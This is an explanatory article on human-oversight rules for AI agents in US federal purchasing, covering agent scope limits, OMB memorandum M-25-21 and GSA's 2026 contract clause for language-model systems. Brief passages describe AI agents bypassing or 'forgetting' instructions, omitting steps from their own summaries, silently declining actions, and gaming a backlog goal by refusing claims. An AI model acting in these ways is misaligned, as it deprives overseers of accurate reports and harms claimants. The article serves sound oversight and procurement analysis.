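# Human-oversight rules for AI agents in government purchasing and regulated industries

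## How a duty of human oversight reaches the design of an AI agent

Human-oversight rules for AI agents are the laws, government policies, contract terms and supervisory guidance that specify a person's role when an organisation gives work to software that can act without step-by-step instructions. They most affect governments, banks, insurers and hospitals, which decide who gets a benefit, a loan or an operation. These organisations were accountable to legislatures and supervisors for such decisions long before they bought any AI.

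Most of the rules address the organisation that uses the agent, but someone else usually builds it. Governments get most of their AI tools from outside vendors, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study with 19 city employees. A welfare office's oversight duty can therefore change the software only through the purchase. The agent's scope, and how much it may do alone, depend on how the duty is worded and how much of it is carried over into the purchase.

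### What an agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as databases, email or other software, to carry out a task over several steps, with some choice over what those steps are. For example, an agent might look up a housing benefit claimant's record, find that a payslip is missing, write to ask for it and then work out the award. A chatbot that only explains the rules for housing benefit is not an agent.

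Official descriptions are similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US federal standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no consensus definition, but describes agents as commonly planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

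NIST limited its questions to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Much of the difficulty of oversight comes from these changes, because a bad payment has already gone out by the time someone notices it, whereas a bad summary only wastes a caseworker's afternoon.

### Limiting the scope

A scope-limited agent is one that its builder or owner restricts in advance to a stated task, a fixed set of tools and permissions, and a limited time or budget. Each limit can be tight or loose independently of the others.

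Limits on an agent's task are the easiest to state but the hardest to enforce. IMDA suggests giving the agent a written operating procedure instead of letting it define every step, and separating agents by function, so that an IT helpdesk agent has no reason to use personnel files. But a written procedure is still an instruction to a language model, which may not follow it.

Limits on tools and permissions are more reliable, because ordinary software can enforce them. An agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone. If an agent needs only some of a tool's functions, the designer can restrict the tool itself, which Safin and Balta (2026) call "tool fencing" in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. For example, a tool for writing to case files might reject any entry in the fields that staff must fill in themselves. Because the check is in the tool, it holds whatever the model attempts. The same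 model can have read-only access in one office and write access in another, so the model's name is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

Limits on time and money restrict how far an agent can carry a mistake. For example, IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which a user's approval for the agent to modify files lasts for only one session. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets, decisions to stop and the handing of problems to a human supervisor all as examples of an agent allocating limited resources to pursue a goal.

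Safin and Balta build reversibility into a five-level scale of what an agent can do. The levels are reasoning over supplied text, using safe local tools, reading from outside sources, making writes that are easy to undo (a draft, a pending record), and making writes that are hard to undo (a payment, a final submission). They insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. A designer can stage the write, so that the agent creates a provisional record and the official record stays unchanged until a separate step commits it.

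### Approval and goals are separate matters

None of these limits puts a person in the loop. People often confuse three different measures: limiting what an agent can do, requiring a person to approve what it does, and restricting the goal it pursues.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose it independently of how capable the agent is. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching can do little, yet has a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user can do more but has little autonomy.

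Suppose a welfare office must have a caseworker decide every claim before the decision takes effect. The office is choosing between two AI agents.

One agent has a broad role. It reads tax, employment and medical records, corresponds with claimants, calculates awards and drafts decisions on every benefit the office runs. It can also issue payments and refusals, but it satisfies the oversight rule because the software holds each one until a caseworker has opened the file and made the decision.

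The other agent only reads the date on a claim form and sends a standard refusal if the form arrived after the deadline. It has one database and one letter template, and no access to the web or the payment system. Nobody looks at the refusals before they go out. Its scope is narrower than the first agent's, but it breaks the rule every time it runs, because some claimants had a good reason for being late and no caseworker considered it.

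Bounding the goal means limiting what the agent tries to achieve and how hard it tries. An agent told to shrink the backlog as far as possible may do best by refusing claims, since a refusal takes less work than an investigation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes designs that weaken this pressure. A "satisficer" takes the first action whose value clears a threshold. A "quantilizer" picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the one with the highest expected value. Either design might make the backlog agent less likely to find a perverse shortcut, but it wouldn't help meet the rule, because it wouldn't supply a caseworker.

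In practice, organisations combine the measures. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, sorted its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent alone handles the 60% of tickets that are minor and reversible. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, such as security changes. The general reason for such arrangements, according to Safin and Balta, is that people have less chance to correct errors when there is less supervision, so the agent has to be limited to what it can handle reliably. This is a sound engineering argument for narrow agents, but it may make no difference to a legal duty, as the deadline agent shows.

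### Which instruments bind whom

The rules come in several legal forms, and the form often matters as much as the wording.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds whomever it names, and courts enforce it. In American usage, a regulation is made by an agency using power delegated by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that the agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it issues a regulation, which then has legal effect. An EU regulation, by contrast, is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state.

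An executive-branch memorandum is an order within the government. The most important ones for AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. OMB addressed its 2025 memorandum on the use of AI, M-25-21, to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, who "must follow" its requirements. The memorandum places no requirements on the companies that sell to those agencies.

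A contract clause is only a proposal until it is signed, and then it binds only the parties that signed it. For a vendor, a signed clause can be the most immediate constraint, because the terms may let the customer withhold payment or end the contract.

Supervisory guidance has the least legal force. The *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* from the OCC, which regulates US national banks, says that guidance lacks the force of law and that the OCC does not take enforcement action based on it. Four other federal financial regulators took the same position, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Statement Reaffirming the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018). Guidance still sets out what the supervisor expects, so a bank that wants to stay on good terms with its examiners has reason to read it closely. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that regulated parties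 may feel pressure to follow guidance even when the agency does not intend it to be binding. Courts also consider what guidance requires, not only how it is labeled. A federal appeals court agreed to review one environmental guidance document despite its disclaimer because it required state authorities to replace deficient monitoring terms in permits.

### From the buyer's duty to the vendor's design

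These instruments work in sequence. The Advancing American AI Act, a statute, required OMB to find a way to align federal AI contracts with federal AI policy. OMB responded with a memorandum to agencies on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), and agencies carry its requirements into their contracts. For example, GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must write the principles of a later memorandum into new contracts and require documentation from vendors, including evaluation scores and user guides.

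The welfare office's purchase would go through four stages.

The process begins with the solicitation, the document that invites vendors to bid. OMB tells agencies to identify a system's foreseeable uses at this stage. As far as practicable, they must also judge whether it is likely to host high-impact AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. The agency then has to turn its legal duty into a requirement that an engineer can build. For example, "Caseworkers must decide claims" becomes "the system shall not issue a decision without a recorded decision by an authorised caseworker". To meet that requirement, the system needs a pending state for every decision, a list of authorised caseworkers, and a log.

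Contract terms then make the commitments in the winning bid binding. IMDA advises buyers to ask for access keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of every tool call. It also prefers approval steps that the system enforces over steps that exist only as instructions to the model, because the agent may bypass or "forget" instructions. For the welfare office, this means a payment tool that will not run without a caseworker's decision, rather than a written instruction asking the agent to wait.

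Testing shows whether the product does what the vendor promised. OMB wants agencies to seek demonstrations before the award, where practicable, in conditions close to real use. Acceptance testing comes at delivery. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. It also recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails or no supervisor can be reached. A tester at the welfare office would try to send a refusal with no caseworker logged in, then switch off the approval queue and see what the agent does.

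Audit comes last and runs for the life of the contract. It depends on decisions made in the earlier stages, because an auditor cannot examine logs that the system never kept or that the vendor has no duty to hand over.

A duty can be lost at any of these points, and the evidence suggests that it often is. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of them, transparency terms (including audit rights and reporting duties) 5.3%, and fairness and accountability terms about 2.4%. These shares are a crude measure, since one well-drafted audit clause may be enough, but some contracts had no such clause. Michigan bought a $47 million unemployment-benefit system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari found no meaningful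 provision in that contract for transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits, and they argue that such terms could have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate. Adding such terms later is hard, and the average state AI contract in another dataset they used ran for seven years.

Some purchases do not start from a requirement. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2026 that vendors had sometimes brought AI to federal agencies that had set no specific AI requirements. StateScoop reports that many government AI tools arrive without a procurement process, often through free partnerships with companies or universities. OMB's purchasing memorandum also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, and AI that a contractor uses when the contract does not call for it.

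### Three strengths of requirement

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, supervise, correct or stop an AI system. Each rule defines it differently, and those differences matter more for design than the shared term. Three labels help distinguish the definitions.

Under a prior-approval requirement, such as the welfare office's rule, a person must decide before a given action takes effect. The workflow must stop for that decision, no matter how accurate the agent has been.

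Under an intervention requirement, a person must be able to monitor, override or stop the system, but need not approve each action. The deadline agent could meet this requirement if a supervisor watched its refusals and could halt or reverse them.

A governance requirement calls for testing, documentation, monitoring or a named person in charge, but does not require a person to take part in each decision. Under such a rule, the deadline agent could run unattended if the office had tested it, documented it and put someone in charge of it.

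In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The original design included the option of a human check before each dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped the check and sent only low-confidence items to a person. That could be a reasonable decision about risk under an intervention or governance requirement, but it would breach a requirement for prior approval of each dispatch, however good the classifier had become.

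The ranking describes how tightly a rule constrains an agent's design, not how safe it makes the agent. A caseworker's approval adds little safety if the caseworker accepts whatever appears on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias.

### Four questions for every rule

The same four questions apply to each rule in the sections that follow:

1. What triggers it? The trigger may be the type of technology, the type of decision or the size of the consequences. An agent can fall under a rule when it refuses a claim and outside it when it books an appointment.
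2. What must a person do, and when? Deciding a case beforehand is a different job from watching a dashboard or signing off an annual test report.
3. What may the agent complete alone? Few rules answer this directly, so the answer usually has to come from what they leave out.
4. What follows from a breach? It may be a fine, a lost contract, an order to stop using the system, or no more than a supervisor's displeasure.

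The three strengths and four questions are a classification made for this comparison. No legislature or regulator sorts its rules this way, and a single law can contain requirements of more than one strength.

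## US civilian agencies: the White House budget office's policy on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, is the main rule for how US civilian agencies use AI. Issued by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), it pushes agencies to adopt AI faster and requires minimum safeguards for high-impact AI.

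M-25-21 does not require a person to approve an agent's decision before it takes effect. Agencies must test, monitor and oversee their high-impact uses of AI, but they decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and the safeguards do not apply to other uses.

### What makes a use high-impact

The policy defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following: civil rights and privacy; access to things such as housing, credit, insurance and jobs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets, including classified information.

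This test does not depend on autonomy, so an agent with twenty tools and a simple scoring model fall into the same category if officials base the same decision on them. The policy does not cover software that follows only human-written rules, because Vought excludes it from the definition of AI. For example, the agent that refuses late benefit claims would not be covered if it used only a fixed rule, but it would be if a machine-learning model read the date on the form.

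Vought does not define "a principal basis". The word "a" suggests that an output can qualify even when the decision also has other grounds, but it is unclear how much the decision must depend on the output.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and moving robots that could seriously injure someone. The benefits category covers deciding who gets or keeps critical benefits, detecting fraud and imposing penalties.

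The presumption is weaker than it looks because, as worded, it applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of the listed categories. For example, it treats a benefits decision as significant enough to qualify, but an agency can still argue that the AI was not a principal basis for that decision. A footnote confirms that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact.

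A use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision, so having someone click "approve" on every output does not by itself exempt an agency from the safeguards. But if a person really makes the decision, the AI may no longer be a principal basis for it, and that can affect whether the use is high-impact.

The most detailed official attempt to draw this line concerns hiring. Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) tells agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. Suppose an AI tool summarises an applicant's documents and recommends rejection. Kupor would generally not treat the tool's output as a principal basis for the decision if an official reads the documents, compares them with the job's requirements and can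 justify the rejection from them. He would if officials in practice approve the tool's outputs without going back to the documents, even if a person signs each one, or if an official's written reasons merely restate the tool's. If nobody can trace a score back to the agency's adopted criteria, the use is probably high-impact, even if a person certifies the score.

Kupor developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB rulings. They cover only hiring, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Still, they show how an agency might reasonably read the test for other decisions.

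OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. Its accompanying blog post, *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, called them "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the result, pointing out in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without the agency treating it as high-impact.

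The objection has force because M-25-21 requires an agency to monitor a use only after the agency has called it high-impact, and that decision depends on how carefully officials review the use's output. An agency that overrates its reviewers is therefore less likely to find out. Kupor does ask for sampling and quality checks. His model paperwork also has the agency reconsider if audits show that the review isn't working as documented, but agencies don't have to use the model wording.

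### The seven minimum practices

Section 4(b) of M-25-21 lists what an agency must do for each high-impact use:

1. Test the AI before deployment and plan for its risks. An agency that cannot see the model or its code must test in other ways, for example by querying the service and observing the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
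3. Monitor the AI after deployment, with periodic human review "where feasible".
4. Train the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process can serve.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

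The fifth practice requires the agency to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". The agency must also give the AI "an appropriate fail-safe" that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices.

This is a loose intervention requirement. The word "intervention" implies that somebody must be able to step in, but not that anybody must decide first. Vought uses the word "suitable", which leaves the agency to determine who that person is, how quickly they must be able to act and what they must know. The other six practices are mainly governance requirements, although the appeals practice involves a person in individual cases after the decision.

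A footnote to the fail-safe sentence gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still determine what oversight is appropriate. I don't think the text makes human approval the norm wherever there is time for it, because the main sentence calls for a fail-safe, and human approval is only one way to build one. An agency could instead cap what the AI agent may pay out in a day, or halt it automatically when its refusal rate jumps.

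### A disability claim, step by step

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants an AI agent to gather the evidence for each claim, draft the decision and issue it. The setting is realistic. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 17 AI uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, just over half of those the agency reported for 2025.

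The table applies M-25-21 to each step, using Kupor's hiring guidance by analogy where the memorandum is unclear.

| Step | Is it high-impact? | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the claim and book a medical examination | Normally not | Complete the step |
| Request medical records and file them | Normally not, unless a missing record leads to a refusal | Complete the step, but not close the claim outside the seven practices |
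| Translate a claimant's letter that directly informs the decision | Presumed so | Complete the translation, with the seven practices in place |
| Summarise the evidence and draft a decision | Depends on whether an examiner independently reviews the evidence | Prepare the draft |
| Issue an award or refusal that rests on the agent's own assessment | Yes | Issue it, with the seven practices in place |
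| Stop an existing benefit or flag suspected fraud | Presumed so | Act, with the seven practices in place |

As the row on issuing decisions shows, M-25-21 would let the agent refuse a disabled person's claim with no examiner involved, provided that the agency had tested the agent, assessed its impact, arranged suitable oversight and offered an appeal. Vought tells agencies to keep complying with whatever law already applies, so a statute or regulation that reserved the decision for an official would still bind them.

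Drafting is harder to classify because it depends on how examiners use the draft, which could differ between two offices with identical software. An agency can plausibly document that the draft was not a principal basis for the decision if the examiner opens the medical records, reaches a conclusion and writes down reasons drawn from them. But if the examiner has eight minutes per claim and signs nearly everything, the draft is a principal basis and the seven practices apply.

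An AI agent that only gathers evidence can still undermine the examiner's independence. If it never requests one hospital's records, the examiner reviews an incomplete file. Vought recognises this kind of risk, noting that AI can affect an outcome when it "silently declines to take an action". A careful agency would therefore log which records the agent looked for and let the examiner ask for more, even if the agency had documented that evidence-gathering was not high-impact.

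The policy gives the agency an incentive to separate an AI agent's clerical work from its issuing of decisions. Because an agency must judge the AI's specific output, it can record the two as separate uses. That division is easier to defend if the agent has a separate tool and separate logs for the final decision than if it runs from intake to refusal as a single process.

It also leaves the agency two legitimate ways to handle decisions. It can employ examiners who really decide, in which case the seven practices may not apply, or it can follow the practices and let the agent decide. The cheapest arrangement is to keep examiners who sign whatever the agent drafts and to record the use as not high-impact. That would breach the policy, but an outsider could not detect the breach from the inventory.

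### Exits from the practices

A use found not to be high-impact is exempt from all seven practices. If the use falls in a category presumed to be high-impact, an official must document the finding for the chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must designate. The officer can reverse the finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the finding and the reasons for it.

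A waiver exempts an AI use from one or more required practices, but the use remains high-impact. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

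Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they meet four conditions. They must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify them, and the agency must track the certification centrally. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to choose. The agency must still apply the seven practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people or months, so a trial of the disability agent in one regional office could affect thousands of claimants and still arguably be "limited". The exemption could matter a good deal because Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were in pilots or not yet deployed.

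M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. OMB encourages intelligence agencies to apply the high-impact rules but does not require them to. The Defense Department, apart from its intelligence agencies, must apply the rules outside national security systems, but it does not have to list its individual uses in an inventory. Separate policies govern the excluded systems. One is a June 2026 presidential memo that pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

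If none of these exceptions applies and a high-impact use does not meet the practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. M-25-21 imposes no fine for missing that deadline. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whom the disability agent wrongly refused would have to appeal under some other law. Enforcement depends on OMB asking questions and on outsiders reading what agencies publish.

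### The 2024 memorandum and later changes

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, but kept much of its structure. M-24-10 had two categories of AI use, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and agencies had to apply extra safeguards to uses in either category or stop them. Brookings describes the 2024 reporting requirement as covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which includes a tool that only advises more easily than M-25-21's wording does. FedScoop noted that M-25-21's examples no longer include uses that concern election integrity or that replace a person's voice or likeness without consent.

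The change in wording had a modest effect on classifications. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the old rule, 175 (85%) were still high-impact under the new one and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that agencies had not flagged under the old rule became high-impact under the new one.

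No later OMB memorandum appears to have amended M-25-21. The White House's list of memoranda up to June 2026 includes no title suggesting an amendment, and Kupor still treated M-25-21 as controlling in late August. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, added requirements for contracts to buy language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

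On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order did not change existing legal definitions, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. The State Department applied the new term to its emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

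The order could matter more in future. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a new definition would not automatically change the scope of M-25-21. Vought took the memorandum's definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and an executive order cannot amend a statute. To change the scope, OMB would have to revise the memorandum.

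### How agencies have complied

Each agency had to publish a plan for complying with M-25-21. Most adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but FedScoop found that they differed in how many steps they took to classify a use and how they applied the practices. The National Archives, for example, planned to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

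OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to list their uses of AI in an annual inventory and provide information about waivers. For 2025, agencies listed 3,611 uses and classified 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

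A count like this partly reflects how agencies read the definition. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. That is perhaps unsurprising for the National Science Foundation, which funds research. It is more surprising for the Small Business Administration, which backs loans, because OMB presumes that AI used to decide loan applications is high-impact. The agency may not use AI for those decisions.

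Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This left the public with no way to check whether those uses were safe. The missing information doesn't show that they were unsafe or even untested, because an agency can run a test and fail to report it.

Some of the gaps closed around the deadline. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. VA had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department told FedScoop it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

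A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people by photographing them.

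Agencies also responded by reclassifying some uses. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records-management system. These changes may well be corrections, since an office assistant is not an obvious basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But they came around the time when agencies first had to make high-impact uses comply or stop using them.

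Waivers were rare. FedScoop identified one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived the independent review. The department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies have little reason to ask for waivers when reclassifying a use as not high-impact is simpler and exempts it from all seven practices.

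Most of this evidence is self-reported by agencies. GAO has reviewed OMB's guidance on AI and privacy and called on OMB to fill gaps in it, as HSToday's *GAO* reports, but in that review it did not assess whether a given agency's reviewers could stop a given system. An inventory entry can confirm only that an agency claims to have a fail-safe, and it would take an inspection to show whether it works.

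### Oversight with fewer staff

Human oversight also requires enough staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a Washington conference on October 21, 2026, that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cutbacks had left too few staff and too little contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted agents to do the work and then report back.

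Rojas proposed to limit the agents instead, giving them "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person only in an agency with a strong risk-management framework, an analysis of its networks and a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously on "zero-trust" principles, checking every user and program instead of trusting those already inside.

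Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop and stressed that AI already threatens security. He said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

M-25-21 allows much of what Rojas proposed. Most federal uses are not high-impact, and the memorandum doesn't require a human in the loop for those. Even for a high-impact use, continuous monitoring by people who can stop the agent might count as "suitable" oversight. Tight permissions are also a good defence against an agent that accesses the wrong database or deletes files. Rojas, a security official talking about networks, seems to have had that sort of failure in mind.

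They help much less when the harmful action is the one the agent is there to perform. The disability agent could refuse thousands of valid claims with only the permission to issue decisions. The agency would still need trained operators to notice the pattern and officials to hear the appeals. If it lacked the staff, its chief AI officer could consider a waiver, but would have to find in writing that the practice impeded critical operations and recertify that finding every year.

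## US federal contracts: the 2026 clause for buying language-model systems

M-25-21 binds only agencies, so vendors' duties have to come from their contracts. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause for purchases of large language models (LLMs) and systems built on them. GSA negotiates standing contracts that other agencies can order from.

GSA's first draft, from March, required vendors to give the government a means of human oversight and summaries of an agent's intermediate steps. The second draft kept some form of that requirement, but it is uncertain whether the final clause does. The final clause lets the government suspend a system at any time and run its own tests on it, and it requires the vendor to report weakened guardrails within seven days. The first draft did not require a person to approve an agent's actions, and no reported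 term of the later versions does.

### From draft to class deviation

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6 as part of a routine update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The text is dated February, though some law firms date it to January. The draft applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

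After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a revision on June 17, announced in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The revision applied only where an LLM would process government data. GSA held a public listening session in July and took written comments until August 3. It issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, effective October 19.

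The GSAR is GSA's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rulebook for the executive branch. A class deviation is an authorised departure from a regulation's published text that applies to a whole category of contracts. GSA (2026) explained in an April memo on its class deviations that staff follow the deviation's text in place of the codified part.

This let GSA put the clause into use before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, could use it even before October 19 and may add it to existing contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Writing it into the regulation would bring another round of public comment. Rescinding the policy would not by itself remove the clause from contracts that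 vendors had already signed.

### Human oversight in the March draft

Paragraph (e)(3) of the March draft required the contractor to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". The wording resembles M-25-21's oversight practice for high-impact AI, but the draft placed the duty on the contractor and applied it to every AI purchase under the clause, however minor the AI's effects.

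The paragraph went further for systems that use reasoning, retrieval or "agentic processes". Such a system had to summarise the steps between the data going in and the output coming out. At a minimum, the summary had to include:

- the system's intermediate actions and decision points;
- which model handled the work, where the system chose among several, and why;
- how the system retrieved data, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

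The government had to be able to see this information in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen.

This intervention requirement covered only the means to intervene. An agent could send a thousand letters without anyone's approval and still comply, as long as the agency could have stopped it and could read what it had done. The draft did not assign anyone to watch the agent, or specify how quickly a stop had to work or when the summaries had to be produced. A log written after the agent had finished would arguably have been enough, although it would help an auditor more than a supervisor trying to stop a wrong payment.

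Another weakness of the summaries was that the draft left the AI system to write them, and a model's description of its own work can omit an important step. Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised the July listening session, reports a comment that summaries alone "may give a false sense of security" and that unsummarised reasoning traces would be better. For an agent's actions, a log kept by ordinary software is better still, because it records each tool call even if the model's summary omits it. A separate paragraph of the March draft came close to requiring such a log. It required the vendor to supply tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data. PilieroMazza, another law firm, notes that the June draft limited this duty to tools that were commercially available and technically feasible.

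GSA seems to have regarded the oversight paragraph, (e), as fundamental. The March draft let an agency and a vendor agree to revise several parts of the clause when placing an order, including those on intellectual property and change notices, but not paragraph (e).

### What survived

The June draft kept the duty in some form. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) lists tools for human oversight and traceability among the draft's obligations. The complaint at the July session about summaries also makes sense only if the draft still called for them.

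There is less evidence about the final clause. Will's account covers suspension, testing, notices, liability and open-source models, but does not mention human oversight or summaries of intermediate steps. This omission doesn't show that GSA deleted the paragraph, since a news article about changes could easily leave out a paragraph that stayed the same. GSA does not expect to post a line-by-line comparison.

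One reported term could partly fill the gap. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law-firm alert, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and "technical capability" when compliance with a requirement depends on how the customer configures and deploys the LLM. This term would oblige the contractor to help make a means of oversight work, but only if the final clause still requires one.

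An agency that needs a stop control or a log of an agent's steps should therefore require it in its own order rather than assume the clause does.

### Can an integrator disclose the steps?

Many companies that sell AI to the government are integrators, which connect a developer's model to tools and data and sell the result. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that integrators cannot "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure" that the June draft required. An integrator has no access to the model's internal logic, training data or test methods, and large developers won't negotiate their standard terms. The Coalition, which represents federal contractors, wanted GSA to limit the disclosure duty to information that the contractor possesses or controls. Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade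 association for software companies, likewise argued that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers.

The objection is sound for only some steps. If a developer hides its model's reasoning or switches models without announcing it, the integrator can't report what happened. But the integrator's own code usually carries out the agent's actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and can record them. The Coalition conceded that a contractor can document its prompts, check its retrieval system and sample its outputs. The objection is stronger when an integrator resells a complete agent hosted by the developer, because the tool calls then run on the developer's machines.

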